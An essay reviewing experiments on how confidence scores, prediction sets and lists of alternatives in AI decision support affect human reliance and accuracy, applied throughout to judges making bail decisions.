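
Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, then saw advice labeled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answers. The advice was scripted to be right on half of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone had solved only about 26%.

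On eight puzzles, correct advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice. On seven others, the script reversed the labels, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People often rejected correct advice labeled "low", and they were more likely to give up a correct answer of their own when wrong advice was labeled "high".

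The researchers call the two sets of puzzles "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but the scores in the miscalibrated set are closer to the backwards scores in the legal research example than to the ones that are somewhat too high. Real tools seldom have mostly backwards scores, so the 18-point difference is probably larger than ordinary overconfidence would cause.

A more common fault is a confidence score that is too high or too low on average. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify where city photos came from, with three choices for each. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only its average confidence score differed between groups.

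| Average score shown | Advice adopted | Rise in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence scores were ten points too high or too low, participants improved by about five points less. Most thought the scores were about right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI realized that its scores were too high, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI realized that they were too low.

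The puzzle and photo experiments show that good scores are better than bad ones. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice without a score, so we can't conclude from them that good scores are better than none.

Nizri and colleagues found that calibrating a real model's probabilities made hardly any difference to how closely people's decisions followed them. They trained one neural network to forecast rain and another to forecast whether borrowers would repay loans, then calibrated both, which reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. They asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity given the forecast, and 175 people how likely they would be to approve a loan.

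This does not necessarily conflict with the photo experiment. The researchers measured how closely decisions followed the forecasts, not how often people decided well, and they could have missed a small effect because each version of a forecast had only 30 or 35 participants. But the result is a reason not to assume that a vendor's work on calibration will change what judges do.

### Showing a number other than the estimate

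Nizri and colleagues also tried changing the numbers to allow for the way people read them. According to prospect theory, an account of how people judge risks and gains, we treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. One formula for this is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where *p* is the probability on the screen, w(*p*) is how large it seems to the reader, and γ sets the strength of the distortion. The researchers used 0.71 for γ, a figure from a survey of people in the United States. A displayed 90% then seems like about 79%, and a displayed 10% like about 17%. Running the formula backwards gives the number to display so that the reader's impression matches the model's estimate.

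In both the rain and the loan experiments, people's decisions followed these adjusted numbers more closely than the calibrated ones, but participants did not report more trust in the model. This result does not show that people made better decisions, because following a forecast more closely is an improvement only when the forecast is good.

In a bail hearing, the adjustment would require the county to display inaccurate risks on purpose, based on a survey that wasn't about judges. Marcus Hale has a 27% risk of missing court. By this formula, his judge would react to that number as if it were about 31%, so the screen would have to show about 22% for her to react as if it were 27%. A defense lawyer who checked the county's records would find that 27% of defendants marked "22%" missed court.

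Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) defend a similar idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They made AI models look more confident than they were, and people's accuracy improved, according to Nizri and colleagues. The legal research example shows how this could happen. Suppose the judge distrusts software and takes 35 points off every score. The calibrated 90% becomes 55%, so she ignores even the good answers and gets 60 right. With the overconfident scores, 99% becomes 64%, which she accepts, and 80% becomes 45%, which she rejects, so she gets 75 right. But for a colleague who doesn't adjust the scores, the same change lowers the total from 75 to 70. A court would have to know how much each judge distrusts the software to exaggerate by the right amount, and a judge who found out about the exaggeration would have good reason to distrust the software more.

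### How well do people judge their own accuracy?

The judge in the example compared each score with her own 60% accuracy. If she had believed she was right 95% of the time, she would have rejected every answer with a calibrated score and gained nothing from the software.

In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers helped some participants bring their confidence in their own answers closer to their accuracy. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. Their final answers were more accurate than the AI's, which were right 75% of the time, while participants without this help did no better than the AI. However, the help did not significantly increase how much the AI's advice improved participants' accuracy, perhaps because the help had already improved their first answers.

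Seeing an AI's confidence scores can also change how confident people are in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), 270 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was just over 80%. On their own, participants were right about 64% of the time.

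After people saw the AI's confidence scores, their confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's level, and it stayed closer to that level than before in the last 40 predictions, which they made without the AI. Their accuracy did not change. About three-quarters of them were already overconfident, but their confidence was still below the AI's, so moving towards it made them more overconfident. Before using the AI, the more accurate participants were also slightly more confident than the others (a correlation of 0.17). There was no significant correlation during or after its use.

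Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly also rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate final predictions. These correlations do not prove that the change in confidence caused the errors. Practice may also explain part of the change, because no group made all 120 predictions without the AI. The researchers argue that confidence did not simply rise overall, since some people whose confidence started above the AI's became less confident.

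This influence on a judge would be less obvious than automation bias. She might reject the recommendation and decide for herself, but still be more confident in her decision because of the percentages she had been reading.

### Learning from feedback

People can learn to adjust for misleading confidence scores if they find out quickly whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a moving cloud of colored dots, followed by an AI's answer about which color had the most dots and a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the result. The colors were equally common, so the score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

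| Scores | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people shown overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as those shown standard scores. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants shown reversed scores were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

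The experiment made learning unusually easy, because someone who knew the pattern could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time by the score alone. The trivia teams saw scores that were a far weaker clue, which limited how much practice could help them.

Feedback can also make people trust good advice too little. In a second photo experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on practice questions. About three-quarters of those shown badly calibrated scores now recognized the problem, and over-reliance on the overconfident AI fell. But people trusted the AI's answers less, which were still right 70% of the time, and rejected more of its good advice. Their final results were not significantly better than those of people who got no such help.

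Recent experience affected doctors too, in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). The doctors diagnosed 30 cases with an AI whose confidence scores matched its accuracy by design. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. When they initially disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. When they initially disagreed with a correct one, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers did not assign levels of trust at random, so other differences between these moments may have contributed. Still, even with accurate scores and prompt feedback, the doctors relied on the AI too much at some times and too little at others.

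In the income experiment, the AI's confidence influenced people's own confidence less when they received feedback on each prediction. At the end, the confidence of participants who received feedback was not significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Participants who received no feedback stayed closer to the AI's confidence level after the AI was removed.

### Which findings could carry over to courts?

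None of these experiments involved judges, and most tested lay people on low-stakes tasks. How much of their findings applies to judges depends largely on whether a judge would ever learn that the software had been wrong.

A judge deciding bail would learn about only some of the tool's errors. She may later hear that a defendant she released on its advice missed a court date, but she would never hear that a defendant she detained would have appeared. Even if the tool were wrong equally often in both directions, she would only see the cases where it was too lenient, which could lead her to trust high risk scores more than she should.

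An appeal court might tell a judge that the software was wrong on a point of law, but perhaps a year later and only if somebody appealed. The rapid learning in the dot experiment is therefore the finding least likely to carry over to judges. Li and Steyvers expect people to find learning harder when feedback is late or missing.

A court could partly make up for this by giving judges practice questions with known answers. Participants in the dot experiment typically finished in about nine minutes, and a judge could spare that much time before using a new research tool. But nobody has shown that what judges learned would last or apply to real cases, and the vendor's next update might change the scores.

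The tendency to follow high scores and doubt low ones is more likely to carry over to judges, because it appears in several tasks and among medical users. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low AI confidence reduced agreement with the AI and slowed diagnosis. Judges would probably react in the same direction, so overconfident scores would probably lead them to accept more bad advice, but how strongly they would react is unknown. The trivia results suggest that experts may pay little attention to a score when they have other clues, and judges with many hearings may not have time to examine low-scored advice more carefully.

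The effect on people's own confidence is also a risk for judges, because their position is closer to that of the participants in the income experiment who received no feedback. But those participants were making quick predictions in an unfamiliar task. A judge with 20 years on the bench may have firmer views about her own ability, accurate or not.

Only the findings about behavior, such as how often people follow advice and how sure they feel, can apply to bail orders, because there is no answer key for measuring accuracy. A court could still give judges immediate feedback if the confidence score meant the share of local judges who would make the same order. After each practice case, the judge could see what the others had decided. Judges trained this way might become very good at predicting their colleagues' decisions, including the wrong ones.

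## Do several alternatives lead to better decisions than one recommendation?

Showing alternatives replaces the single recommendation, whereas a confidence score only adds to it. Testing whether this replacement improves decisions requires two groups who answer the same questions using the same software, one shown a single recommendation and the other shown the alternatives. Few experiments have done this. Several instead compare people shown the alternatives with people given no help, but a single recommendation might also have improved on no help.

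### Miller's argument against recommendations

The fullest case for dropping recommendations comes from Miller, who introduced Bluster and Prudence. His argument has roughly five steps.

1. People handle recommendations badly. They ignore good ones because they distrust the software, or follow bad ones because they trust it too much.
2. Explanations have not solved this, because many people pay little attention to them.
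3. Part of the trouble is control. When software opens with an answer, the person no longer decides which option to examine.
4. Recommendations also fit poorly with how people decide. Experts use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. The usual explanation gives them only the evidence for the recommended option and against its rivals.
5. Software should therefore supply evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to consider. With no recommendation to follow, people will rely on the evidence and their own expertise, and both over-reliance and under-reliance will fall.

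The experiments with confidence scores support the first step, at least for lay people, but the second has weaker support. Miller cites experiments where explanations failed to reduce over-reliance or even increased it, and one where people felt they understood explanations that contained no useful information. But he acknowledges that other studies found a benefit, and in the LSAT experiment people who saw explanations did far better than those who saw only the AI's answer. He also notes that most of the discouraging results come from lay people with little at stake; judges might pay more attention.

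Some evidence on control comes from "cognitive forcing", which includes making people decide before they see the recommendation. According to Miller, it slightly reduced over-reliance in experiments by Buçinca and colleagues but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked it least of the designs they tried. Miller argues that cognitive forcing is still Bluster with a delayed recommendation, because the software helps only with the option it recommends. That distinction is fair, but it means the case for Prudence needs separate evidence.

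Miller's informal survey doesn't show that alternatives lead to better decisions, because it measured only preference. He asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, and only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. People can prefer help that doesn't benefit them, and the forcing experiments suggest they can also dislike help that does.

The last step is partly true by definition, since nobody can over-rely on a recommendation they weren't given. A judge can still go wrong by trusting a list that leaves out the right court order, or by giving too much weight to one vivid piece of evidence. Alternatives are an improvement only if people make better final decisions with them.

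### How well must a person choose from a list?

A prediction set is a list of answers that probably includes the correct one, but the judge still has to pick it out. Suppose a research tool's top answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, and its two-option lists contain the right answer on 90. Someone who always copies the top answer gets 70 right, while someone who sees only the lists and knows nothing about the subject has to guess and gets about 45 right.

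Hullman and colleagues include this guesser among their models of how people might use a prediction set. Each option on the list gets a probability of 1/|*v*|, where |*v*| is the number of options listed, and everything else gets zero. Real users will usually know more than that. For a person who always picks from the list,

share of right answers = coverage × share of correct picks when the answer is listed

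To match the 70 right answers from copying, she has to pick the right answer from 70 of the 90 lists that contain it, or 78%. A lawyer who knows the statute might manage this easily. A list is therefore most useful to someone who has information the software lacks, like the judge who has read Marcus Hale's hospital record.

People don't always copy a single recommendation, though, so the arithmetic can't settle which display is better in practice.

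### Trials of prediction sets

In one of the most careful trials, Cresswell and colleagues asked 450 people to name objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identify the emotion in online comments, or say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set. Neither list showed probabilities.

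The table gives the improvement in standard deviations, which measure how much participants differed from one another. An improvement of 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

| Task | Prediction set compared with no help | Prediction set compared with fixed list of three | Model's top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

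All six improvements were statistically significant. On the emotion task, for example, people with prediction sets got 59.1% right and those with fixed lists got 55.4%. People with fixed lists also did better than people with no help on the emotion and name tasks, but their advantage on the object task was not significant.

The prediction sets did not consistently save time. On the name task, people who used them were significantly faster than both other groups. Speed did not differ significantly on the other two tasks, and on the emotion task the people with no help were the fastest on average.

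No group in this trial saw a single recommendation, but the last column of the table shows how someone who always copied the model's top answer would have done. On the emotion task, copying would have got about 67% right, eight points more than people achieved with the prediction sets. To match that, people would have had to pick correctly from about 73% of the sets that contained the answer, and they managed 64% at most. Copying would also have beaten them on the name task. People did better than the model only on the object task, and they did so even without help.

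The prediction sets helped most when they contained just one option. Those sets were effectively single recommendations, shown only when the model was fairly sure, so part of the gain may come from recommending one answer at those times. Cresswell and colleagues also tested a less efficient version on the emotion task, with sets that averaged 2.77 options instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer of the sets had one option.

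*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did include a single recommendation. Its 600 participants each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help. The other groups saw either the model's top answer with its probability, its ten most likely answers with their probabilities, or a prediction set without probabilities. Everyone could choose a label that was not shown.

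Across all the images, people with no help got 41% right, compared with 63% for those with the single recommendation, 64% with the ten answers and 66% with the prediction set. So almost all of the benefit came from having any kind of help. But the results varied widely between kinds of image. The researchers had distorted three-quarters of the images, with effects such as blur or artificial snow, to see what happens when a model is used on cases unlike those it was trained on.

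| Images | Single recommendation | Ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model, distorted | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard for the model, undistorted, shorter sets | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Hard for the model, distorted, shorter sets | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard for the model, distorted, longer sets | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy distorted images, the single recommendation worked best, because the model's top answer was always right and extra options only gave people more ways to go wrong. The case for a prediction set is strongest on the undistorted hard images. The model's top answer was right for only 40% of them, but the sets, which averaged eight labels, contained the right one 90% of the time.

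On the third group in the table, the model's top answer was always wrong. People who saw it did worse than people with no help, who got 23.6% right, so it probably misled some of them. On the last group, where the prediction sets contained 91 labels on average, people who saw the sets did about as well as people with no help, who got 52.2% right.

The researchers chose these images to cover a range of difficulty, so prediction sets' overall three-point lead over the single recommendation would grow or shrink with a different mix of easy and hard images. To choose between the two displays, a court would need to know how often its tool's first choice was wrong and how often the list still included the right answer.

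The benefit also depends on the number of possible answers. A prediction set can help a lot when it cuts 1,000 labels down to eight, some of which the person might never have thought of. Hale's judge has only four options and already knows them all. She would never face a list of 91, but narrowing her options to two would also help her less.

The longer lists also did not make people more independent of the software. On the undistorted images, 39% of those who saw a single recommendation took all their answers from the display, compared with 90% of those who saw a prediction set. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a longer list is more likely to contain the answer the person had in mind. But some people who saw one obviously wrong answer looked for a better one, and the researchers suspect that a longer list made it harder to notice that something was wrong.

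An earlier trial by Babbar and colleagues also compared prediction sets with a single answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, participants trusted the sets more and found them more useful, but the trial was unlikely to detect a difference in accuracy with only 15 people in each group. Cresswell and colleagues add that the experimenters picked some images because the model's top answer was wrong, which favored the sets.

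### Should people have to choose from the list?

In another line of research, people must choose from the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, had 2,751 people label images with the help of prediction sets. People were more accurate when they had to choose an answer from the set than when the instructions encouraged them to do so but let them choose something else.

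In an invented example, the list contains the right answer for 95 of 100 images. People who are free to choose an answer outside the list do so on ten of those 95 images and get all ten wrong. They would have got seven of the ten right by choosing from the list. On the other five images, they find the right answer themselves twice. Requiring them to choose from the list therefore gains seven right answers and loses two.

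The result depends on those two numbers. A person who knows a lot that the software does not will more often have good reason to choose an option outside the list, so the rule will harm her decisions more. Like the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues, this one doesn't show whether lists lead to better decisions than a single recommendation, because it compared two ways of using a list.

The strict version leads some people to a wrong answer when they would have been right without the list. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and presents a method that keeps its rate below a limit the designer chooses. The researchers found that reducing this harm also reduced overall accuracy. Their method relies on an assumption about how people would have answered with a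 different list, which they describe as natural but impossible to verify.

A later experiment came closer to comparing a list of options with always following a single recommendation. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire one burning tile at a time. An AI agent scored each possible move from 0 to 1, and players could choose only moves that scored within a set gap of the best one. A gap of 0 in effect left the move to the software, while a gap of 1 let the player make any move.

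The best setting was in between. Players with these limited choices scored about 30% more than people who played without help, and over 2% more than the AI agent playing alone. The AI agent was much better than unaided players, so even a small improvement on its score means people contributed something. But the researchers did not compare the limited choices with a recommendation that players were free to refuse. They also used the score from every game to find the best setting, and bail courts have no comparable score to use.

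In court, the strict version would also defeat one purpose of showing alternatives, which is to leave the decision to the judge. If Hale's list contained only cash bail and detention, his judge could not order supervised release even if she had read the hospital record and was sure the law required it. The experiments raise the awkward possibility that lists improve accuracy most when they restrict people's choices.

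### Equal coverage can produce unequal results

Prediction sets can also help more with some groups of cases than with others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments on three tasks, in which people mostly did better with sets than without help. But on two of the tasks, the sets widened the accuracy gap between groups.

In the experiments, giving every group the same coverage widened the gaps between groups on the two tasks that already had them and created a gap on the third.

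The likely reason is that the lists differ in length. If a model is less reliable for one group, the designer has to give that group longer lists to reach the same coverage, and people choose less accurately from longer lists. A county could then truthfully report 90% coverage both for defendants with a fixed address and for those without one, while its judges made more mistakes about the second group. To detect this, the county would have to measure the accuracy of the judges' decisions as well as the coverage of the lists, which again requires knowing which orders were correct.

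### Opposing arguments in radiology

There is less evidence for two-sided displays. Cabitza and colleagues chose difficult X-rays for their fracture study. The surgeons and radiologists first recorded a diagnosis without help, then saw two activation maps, which highlight the areas of an image that count towards a given answer. One map supported a diagnosis of fracture and the other a diagnosis of no fracture.

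Experienced clinicians diagnosed the complex cases significantly more accurately after seeing the maps (p = 0.045), and the researchers report an overall increase in accuracy of 0.24, presumably 24 percentage points. Confidence also rose, especially on complex cases. Less experienced clinicians benefited less, and the researchers suggest that weighing two opposing maps may have required too much mental effort.

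Judges are experienced at weighing opposing arguments, so this result would be encouraging for courts if the evidence were stronger. Everyone in the study diagnosed the images first without help and then with the maps, so some of the gain could have come from looking at a difficult X-ray twice. A group that took a second look without the maps would have shown how much. The result for experienced clinicians also comes from only part of a group of 16, and its p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

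Above all, the study did not compare the two maps with a single recommendation. One map and a diagnosis might have helped just as much, or might have misled the clinicians when the diagnosis was wrong. The researchers call the study exploratory. Their first concern was whether leaving out the recommendation would harm accuracy, and the results give no sign that it did.

The hate-speech experiment that Fregosi and Cabitza planned would fill part of this gap, because it would show a second group the system's classification instead of the two arguments. A search of one preprint archive found no results from the experiment.

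When the results appear, they may still understate how much a recommendation influences people, because both groups must give their own answer before they see anything from the AI. This step is a form of cognitive forcing, and it probably reduces automation bias even in the group that sees a single recommendation. Judges who see the recommendation as soon as they open a file don't get this protection.

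The researchers also plan to compare how much the two groups rely on the AI, which will be hard to do fairly. A participant who changes her answer after seeing a single classification has probably followed the AI. In the other group, the AI always shows arguments for both the right and the wrong answer, so a participant who changes her answer has accepted one of its arguments and rejected the other. Final accuracy is easier to compare, and the researchers leave open the possibility that it will be higher with the single classification.

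### Testing hypothesis-driven support

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a version of Prudence. Their tool calculates the "weight of evidence" for a hypothesis, which depends on how much more common a piece of evidence is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In its standard form,

weight of evidence = log [P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*)]

where *e* is the evidence and *h* the hypothesis. For example, suppose 40% of defendants who miss court have missed a date before, compared with 20% of those who appear. The ratio is 2, so with logarithms to base 2, an earlier missed date has a weight of +1 in favor of the hypothesis that Hale will miss court. If 25% of those who miss court have steady work, compared with 50% of those who appear, his job has a weight of −1. The two pieces of evidence cancel out.

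In the experiments, people who used this tool made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation, though their under-reliance was slightly higher. They also did better than people who saw only the AI's explanation. These results are the most direct support for Miller's argument, although he is one of the researchers.

Benk and Miller found no such gain in accuracy. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present in each set. The puzzles contained words designed to suggest a theme that wasn't there. Participants got AI help that GPT-4 had written beforehand, which was right 70% of the time. They did ten practice puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

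The researchers assigned each of the 290 participants to one of five conditions. One group worked without AI. A second saw a yes-or-no recommendation, a third saw the recommendation with an explanation and cues about uncertainty, and a fourth could explore other interpretations alongside the recommendation. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of evidence, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Hypothesis-driven support may improve accuracy only when the evidence it supplies is good enough. Benk and Miller add a way to look for changes that don't show up in overall accuracy.

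### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Suppose two judges, Ortiz and Lund, each predict whether the same 200 defendants would miss a court date if released. Suppose also that we know 100 of them would and 100 would not.

| | Judge Ortiz | Judge Lund |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" to those who would miss court | 50 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Says "yes" to those who would appear | 16 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
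| Correct in total | 134 of 200 | 134 of 200 |

Both judges are right 67% of the time, but Lund wrongly expects 50 reliable defendants to miss court, while Ortiz makes that mistake about only 16. Ortiz overlooks 50 defendants who would miss court, and Lund overlooks 16. The judges are equally good at telling the two groups apart but have different evidence thresholds, meaning they require different amounts of evidence before predicting that a defendant will miss court.

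Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures these two things separately. The hit rate H is the share of true cases to which a person says yes, and the false alarm rate F is the share of false cases to which she says yes. The function Z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. Then

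sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For Ortiz, d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1 and c is −0.5 × (0 − 1) = +0.5. For Lund, d′ is 1 − 0 = 1 and c is −0.5 × (1 + 0) = −0.5. Their sensitivity (d′) is the same. A positive threshold (c) means a person leans towards no, and a negative threshold means she leans towards yes.

Benk and Miller found that recommendations moved people in Lund's direction.

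| Display | Change in threshold compared with no AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | Yes |
| Recommendation, explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 | Yes |
| Recommendation and exploration of alternatives | −0.21 | Yes |
| Evidence and uncertainty, no recommendation | −0.09 | No |

Someone with a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 1.16, the study's estimated baseline, would recognize about 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly see a theme in about 5% of the puzzles without one. If a recommendation lowered that threshold by 0.19, those figures would rise to about 32% and 7%.

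The recommendation lowered the threshold by about the same amount whether or not people could explore other interpretations. If a court keeps the recommended order on the screen, listing other options beneath it may therefore do little to reduce its influence. The threshold fell most in the group that saw uncertainty cues, but that group also saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a confidence score.

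The contrast between the displays with and without a recommendation is less certain than it looks. The display without one also lowered the threshold slightly, and although this change was not significant, it may not have been zero. Its effect differed from that of the plain recommendation by only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance, since each comparison had a standard error of about 0.06. The evidence is stronger for the recommendation with explanations, where the difference was 0.25.

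The change in threshold, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", is a bias only compared with people who had no AI. The high baseline shows that those people were very reluctant to say yes, perhaps too reluctant. In the example above, the lower threshold would make the person slightly more accurate if themes were present in half the puzzles, because she would recognize seven more themes in every 100 and make only two more false alarms. Whether the lower threshold is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

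A change in the threshold would matter a lot in a bail court. If a tool asked whether a defendant was likely to miss court, a lower threshold for answering yes would probably lead to more detention, but if it asked whether he could safely go home, a lower threshold would lead to more release. The experiment shows that a display can change the threshold without changing overall accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a judge's threshold would rise or fall. A court that checked only how often its judges were right would miss a shift in either direction.

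The threshold also kept falling with experience among people given a plain or explained recommendation, and was significantly lower in the last ten puzzles than in the practice puzzles. The group without AI and the group that only explored evidence showed no such change. Sensitivity improved in all five groups, most among those who explored the evidence without a recommendation. That fits Miller's idea that people learn more when they have to do the work, but the experiment lasted only 20 puzzles.

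Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the change in threshold as novices. They use "expert" to mean someone who knew more about the task, and none of their participants was a professional in it. Participants who knew more were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold. That is not quite the same as showing that recommendations moved everyone's threshold equally, and it is weak evidence of how a judge who has applied a legal standard of proof for 20 years would respond.

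### The cost in time and effort

People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate overall than those who saw only a recommendation, but they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds.

Nobody knows how much time hypothesis-driven support would add in a courtroom. If it added 20 seconds to each case, a judge with 40 bail hearings would need about 13 extra minutes. If it made every hearing two-thirds longer, a three-hour list would take five hours. The second figure is probably too high because lawyers speak for much of a hearing, but a real case file also contains far more evidence to explore than 16 words.

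Participants in the image experiment took about 20 minutes over their 16 images, and those who saw ten answers or a prediction set were only slightly slower than the others. Zhang and colleagues also asked people what they would pay to use their display again, and the answers were about the same for every kind of display, between $1.70 and $1.84. People who had used prediction sets apparently did not notice that the sets had helped a little more than the other displays.

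If judges don't notice a benefit either, they may not keep making the extra effort. Experimenters can require people to look at the evidence, or pay them for right answers, but a judge who is running late can enter her first idea in the empty field, glance at the reply and sign the order. Miller expects people will often choose less work even when it leads to worse decisions. A court could reserve the slower display for hearings where the prosecutor asks for detention, which would fit his advice to use it for serious, less frequent decisions.

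## Can the list of alternatives itself steer a judge?

Before Marcus Hale's judge sees a list of alternatives, someone has decided which orders it includes, which numbers go beside them and when it appears. The master's thesis *AI-Assisted Judging* (Sivri, 2025) argues that rankings, confidence scores and default options can make some outcomes seem preferable to others. If so, a list is also advice, and a judge may be less wary of it than of a recommendation because it looks neutral.

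Most of the evidence comes from experiments without any AI. Some test a principle called context-independence, under which a judge who prefers supervised release to cash bail should still prefer it after learning that detention is also available. *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reports five experiments on legal decisions, which found that people break this principle in two ways. They like an option more when it is in the middle of the range than at one end (the compromise effect), and when the list also contains a similar but worse option (the contrast effect).

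### A fifth option that nobody chooses

In a shopping experiment on the compromise effect, Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between a camera for $169.99 and a better one for $239.99, and half chose each. When another group could also choose a still better camera for $469.99, 72.2% of those who picked one of the two cheaper cameras took the one for $239.99. Guthrie (2003), in *Panacea or Pandora's Box?*, cites this experiment to argue that extra options can mislead negotiators.

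The table shows Hale's four options in order of severity, then the same list with a harsher one added.

| | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promise to appear | Promise to appear |
| 2 | Supervised release | Supervised release |
| 3 | Cash bail | Cash bail |
| 4 | Detention, with a review after 30 days | Detention, with a review after 30 days |
| 5 | | Detention until trial, without review |

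Cash bail is the second-harshest of the four orders, but adding the fifth puts it in the middle. Nothing about Hale has changed, and his judge may never seriously consider the fifth order. But if she wants a moderate order, cash bail now seems to fit.

The effect might be weaker here than with the cameras, because the list already had one order harsher than cash bail. A closer match would be software that adds detention to a list of supervised release and cash bail.

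Prediction sets could cause such shifts by accident. In the earlier example, lowering the accepted error rate from 10% to 5% added cash bail to the two options on Hale's list. Supervised release would then go from the harshest option on the list to the middle one, even though the model's probabilities for Hale hadn't changed. A vendor that promised courts higher coverage could lead judges to order supervised release more often.

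A judge can have a good reason to change her mind when an option is added. Guthrie repeats an example from Kelman and colleagues, in which a diner who prefers chicken to pasta learns that the restaurant also serves veal parmesan. The diner might sensibly switch to pasta, because the veal suggests that the kitchen specializes in Italian food. Similarly, a judge who sees detention in a prediction set can infer that the model gave it a fairly high probability. If the screen lists detention for every defendant, she learns nothing about Hale from seeing it there and has no reason to think better of cash bail.

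These effects don't seem to depend on shopping habits. *Not Just for Consumers* reports compromise and contrast effects in a simple visual perception task, and suggests that they may come from the basic way people compare options.

### A worse version of one option

In their best-documented legal example, Kelman and colleagues asked students to advise a professor who believed that her university had denied her tenure because she was a woman. The university offered either $45,000 and an admission of liability, or an affirmative action plan for her department, but no money or admission. Half the students chose each offer.

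Another group saw a third offer, in which the university would admit liability and give $35,000 to the professor's favorite charity. This was clearly worse than the first offer, because she could take the $45,000, give away $35,000 herself and keep the rest. But adding it made the first offer much more popular. The share choosing the $45,000 rose to 74% according to Guthrie, or 76% according to *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013).

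Guthrie found a larger shift among first-year law students, who imagined ending a law partnership and disagreeing with their partner about a painting worth $40,000. They could let the partner keep it for $20,000, or sell it back to the artist and share the proceeds. Given these two options, 35% let the partner keep it. When a third option let the partner pay the $20,000 in four yearly installments, which is plainly worse than getting the money at once, 70% let the partner keep the painting.

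Bordalo and colleagues explain such results by what stands out in a comparison. Suppose a shopper values a French wine at $30 and an Australian one at $20, and they sell for $20 and $10. The French wine is 1.2 times the average value ($25) but 1.33 times the average price ($15), so its price stands out and the shopper buys the Australian wine. Now the shop adds another French wine, which the shopper also values at $30, and sells it for $30. The average price rises to $20. The first French wine now has an average price but still has an above-average value, so its value stands out and the shopper buys it.

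Something similar could happen on Hale's screen if it listed cash bail of $1,000 twice, once payable online and once payable only in person at the jail on weekdays. The second version gives the court no extra security, so no judge would prefer it. But it would make the first version look convenient, and it might be listed only because the county's computer system has a separate code for each payment method.

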